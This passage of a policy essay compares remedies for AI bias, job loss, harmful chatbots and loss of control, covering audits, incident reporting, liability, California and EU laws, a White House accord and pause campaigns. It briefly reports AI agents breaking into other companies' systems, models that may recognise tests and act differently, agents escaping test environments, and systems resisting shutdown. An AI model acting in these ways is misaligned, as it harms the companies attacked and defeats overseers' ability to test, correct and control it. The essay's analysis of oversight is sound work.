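Neither study measures whether safety research takes anything away from ethics research. If the two fields employ mostly different people, cutting one wouldn't automatically add staff to the other, since a specialist in the internal workings of neural networks might not want to study housing discrimination. The fields may still compete for the same students and grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding may be one of the main causes of the hostility, but they didn't examine it.

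### Are warnings of doom good for business?

Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, but a company can exaggerate a danger that is real. The economist Paul Krugman wrote before the November 2026 elections that there was "surely an element of financially motivated hype" in the industry's warnings, which imply that a technology able to destroy the world must be a good investment. He also called the danger real and described the ability of AI models to break into secure systems as shocking.

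Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that much of the research from corporate laboratories was junk science, which other scientists couldn't reproduce and which didn't measure what it claimed to. One of their examples was a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Their demand for tests that outsiders can repeat is still a good one. But AI agents have since broken into other companies' computers, with outside investigators examining the largest case, so the idea that dangerous abilities are mostly hype is now harder to defend.

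Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both excited investors and frightened other people. They add that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger. Frightening people also invites regulation. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Krugman cites, only 28% of Americans wanted AI to go full speed ahead. If the warnings were meant to make AI popular, they have failed, though investors may react differently from voters.

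Caution has also cost some companies money, which is some evidence that their warnings aren't just advertising. OpenAI paused training in 2026 and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. But it did so after its agents had attacked another company, and it may have been trying to avoid lawsuits or a worse scandal, so these decisions don't prove that its earlier warnings were sincere.

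People who have left these companies are harder to accuse of marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. Fortune (2026) describes later departures, including those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he resigned before his shares in the company had vested, which means he gave up shares he could have earned by staying.

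Leike's post got 6.1 million views and Sharma's got about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although according to Fortune his argument was not obviously new. A person who gives up money to issue a warning probably believes it, but he can still be wrong. We also can't infer much about his former managers from his sincerity, since they may share his fears, profit from the product and see no contradiction.

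In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements kept employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues see this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of harm in general and wasn't using extinction as a distraction. But a company could do both, by talking freely about what some future AI could do to humanity while stopping an engineer from reporting a fault in the current one.

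Companies can also use the distraction argument for their own purposes. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that existing problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta also had a commercial reason to prefer that view, because rules about catastrophic risk would apply to its future models.

One useful test is how a company that warns about future dangers treats its current users. Before releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI had prepared much better for malicious users than for sycophancy, though that doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe caused the gap.

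## Would the same policies answer different objections?

Some policies would answer more than one objection. An auditor can check an AI system both for bias and for attempts to evade control, though each needs its own test. A duty to report incidents can cover a chatbot that encourages suicide as well as an agent that escapes from a test environment. Other remedies answer only one objection. Paying people who lose their jobs does nothing for someone an algorithm has misjudged, and a pause in developing new models leaves the existing ones in use.

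| Remedy | Bias | Job loss | Harm from chatbots | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yes, if they compare groups | No, the software works as sold | Yes, if they test long conversations | Partly, as models may recognise a test |
| Incident reporting | Partly, as bias shows up in patterns | Only counts the losses | Yes | Yes, if it covers near misses |
| Liability | Yes, but victims may not know | No, automation is legal | Yes, if victims can prove the cause | Only for harm a company could pay for |
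| Limits on use | Yes | In a few occupations | Yes | Not for models a company keeps to itself |
| Slower pace or pause | No | Delays some of it | Little | Yes, if researchers use the time |
| Redistribution | No | Yes | No | No |

### What an audit can find

Ethics and safety researchers have both developed ways to audit AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers propose standard documents that describe a model and its data, as well as methods for detecting bias. Safety papers propose risk assessments and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

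To test hiring software for bias, an auditor might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race, which would clearly reveal a large gap. But suppose the same model has a 1 in 10,000 chance, on any task, of breaking into a computer it was told to leave alone. If the auditor watches it do 1,000 tasks, she has a 90% chance of seeing no break-in. She would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and that assumes the model behaves the same when it recognises a test. A model could therefore pass a fairness audit or a safety audit and still have the problem the other audit is meant to find.

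Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo audits. California took a milder approach in September 2026. Its SB 813 creates a voluntary system for independent organisations with suitable expertise to assess AI models, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

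Auditors also need a standard to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for listing audits and risk evaluations as separate obligations, when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. If nobody has agreed what counts as a dangerous result, two honest auditors can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

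### Reporting what went wrong

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, lets AI companies and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Incident reporting suits loss of control, because an incident such as a break-in is an event that someone can date and describe. Bias is harder to report, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and only someone who can compare thousands of them will find the pattern.

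California will soon require a kind of incident report for job losses too. Employers there already have to give notice before mass layoffs. From January 2027, if AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause, SB 951 will require them to say so at the top of the notice and to list the jobs affected, the tasks they are automating and the type of technology, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

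But a company that merely stops recruiting beginners, as the payroll records suggest many have, doesn't send anyone a notice. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, says the bill also directs the state to study AI's effect on hiring. We may learn more from that study than from the notices. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic campaign adviser, also raised the problem, in the discussion Mills reports, that employers and their former staff may disagree about whether automation caused a layoff.

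### Making companies pay

Liability law can compensate victims of bias or of a harmful chatbot if they can find out what happened and prove the cause. It doesn't help a translator whose employer lawfully replaced her with AI. Two bills in Congress would extend liability to disobedient AI agents by letting victims of hacking sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

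The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only about harm they could pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The average cost to the world is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its average loss is $5 billion. Spending $20 billion to remove the risk would therefore save the world money but lose the company money. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe of that size. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Mills' panel that liability law could handle some specific harms but not existential risk.

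### Limits on how companies may use AI

The European Union's AI Act covers both discrimination and systemic risk but attaches different duties to each. A company that sells hiring software has to examine its training data for bias and design the software so that people can oversee it. A company that develops a general-purpose model with systemic risk has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. Separating these duties makes sense because a company may sell hiring software without ever training a large model, or the reverse.

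The duties also start at different times. Those for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed those for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 or later, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The duties that address objections to biased software will start more than two years after those that address worries about the most powerful models.

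From July 2027, California's SB 947 will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel records or interviews. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could avoid this requirement by claiming that the software only gave advice.

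This partly satisfies people who want a human to judge them. But Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, so the new law would not help someone with Derek Mobley's complaint about rejected applications. It also doesn't stop employers from replacing workers. A manager can still dismiss an accountant because software does her work, as long as he makes the decision himself.

Other California laws protect particular jobs. According to the unions, the state's public schools must now employ people instead of AI, and California State University can't replace its teaching staff with AI. Such rules are easiest to defend where the customer also wants a human, as many parents presumably do, and would be much harder to justify for jobs like checking invoices.

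Money is the main remedy for workers these laws don't cover. Democratic Senator Mark Warner has proposed a national fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep staff. It would draw on revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres. Such a fund could help a 40-year-old accountant train as a nurse, though the new job might not last. Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, doubted on Mills' panel that a universal basic income would pay people enough.

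### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members.

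Trump called this "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. That seems to let each company pick its own auditor, who might hesitate to criticise a client.

The controls focus on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without permission. These are close to safety researchers' concerns, but a company could comply fully even if its chatbot flattered unhappy teenagers. In March, the administration had addressed several of the public's other objections in a legislative framework that asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging and respect intellectual property. None of the framework's aims listed in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing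 AI’s worst harms* (2026) concerns loss of control. So the White House has addressed the two sets of concerns in separate documents, neither of which binds companies.

Newsom signed SB 947 and SB 951 the day after the accord. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, contrasted the two laws with the administration's support for self-regulation.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a 3 December meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to apply, which is the kind of problem the Institute for Security and Technology had described. Still, the companies agreed to these dates publicly, so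 missing them would be embarrassing.

### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They plan bills on independent testing, liability and electricity costs, but Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if everyone voted, Democrats would have to win over 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

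They may find those votes more easily for limiting electricity costs than for AI safety. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25, more than two-thirds, to advance a bill that would protect customers from energy costs caused by data centres. The bill would also change the federal permit process, and some senators may have voted for it mainly for that reason.

The FRONTIER Act also has support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a model like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

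More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain.

### Who wants to slow down, and why

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, was signed by people who agree on little else, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement's introduction mentions people becoming economically obsolete, losing their freedom and dignity, and possibly dying out, and someone could support the ban because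 of any one of these fears.

The calls of 2026 also came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" had nearly the same title as "Pacing the Frontier", a July appeal. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

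These men may sincerely fear the technology, but they also run leading AI companies, and a coordinated slowdown could protect them from rivals trying to catch up. They might need the government's permission for one, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. He and Amodei could both sign the White House accord because it doesn't include a slowdown.

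Campaigners want much more. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, some existing systems might already qualify.

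Sanders also connects this campaign with the one against data centres. He cited the November ballots as a reason for a national ban, according to the Cato Institute. More than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had asked Congress for a national moratorium in December 2025, mainly because of effects on energy, water and the climate. Mamo opposes a national ban because some places want the investment.

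In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. People can agree on that for quite different reasons, and those reasons matter when deciding when to end a pause. A safety researcher might be satisfied once developers can show that they control their models, but that would not satisfy a translator or someone who lives beside a data centre.

### Remedies that get in each other's way

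A company can watch for misuse, ban dangerous customers and withdraw a model only if it keeps the model's weights private. But publishing the weights lets outsiders study the model without asking permission. Karvonen and Marks' method of removing race and gender from a model's processing, for example, needs access to the weights. Keeping weights private also leaves the most capable systems in the hands of a few companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers mostly treat open models as a misuse problem, while ethics papers focus more on who is accountable for them.

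A company could let approved researchers examine the weights on its premises. That would allow more scrutiny without giving criminals access to the model, but it would not reduce the concentration of power. The company might also approve only friendly researchers.

A pause on frontier models distracts from the limits of other remedies more than it conflicts with them. The hospital software that underestimated black patients' health needs was a simple prediction program, so a pause in 2019 would not have affected it. Companies could also keep replacing workers with existing models, which many have barely begun to use. And a pause could shrink Warner's fund for displaced workers, since fewer data centres would presumably mean less revenue.

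Federal law could create a sharper conflict between safety campaigners and workers. AI companies want one national standard instead of 50 state ones, and a safety campaigner might accept that in exchange for compulsory audits of frontier models. If the deal cancelled all state laws on AI, Californian workers could lose SB 947. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

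### What restrictions might cost

Opponents of regulation argue that it could delay medical advances, slow the economy and let China take the lead. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Cato Institute adds that one state's rules on developing models can become national rules in practice, because a company won't build a separate model for Colorado. It also warns that laws against AI discrimination can restrict what developers and users express.

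In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also from Cato, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass lighter rules that address the main concerns without giving up innovation. That argument works better for audits and incident reports, which cost little compared with training a frontier model, than for problems a company could fix only by delaying its products.

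The medical argument deserves a serious answer, because the deaths of people waiting for a treatment matter as much as deaths in an accident. If a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives, it would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 80,000, even if we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. People who take extinction seriously will find a reduction of that size easy to believe. But nobody can measure the effect, and a pause could even raise the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

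Opponents of a pause therefore have a stronger argument when they question whether it would work than when they only count what would be lost. A pause that bound only American companies would give up some of the benefits of AI and might not make anyone safer. The same objection has little force against a rule that a person must check the evidence before a California employer dismisses someone.
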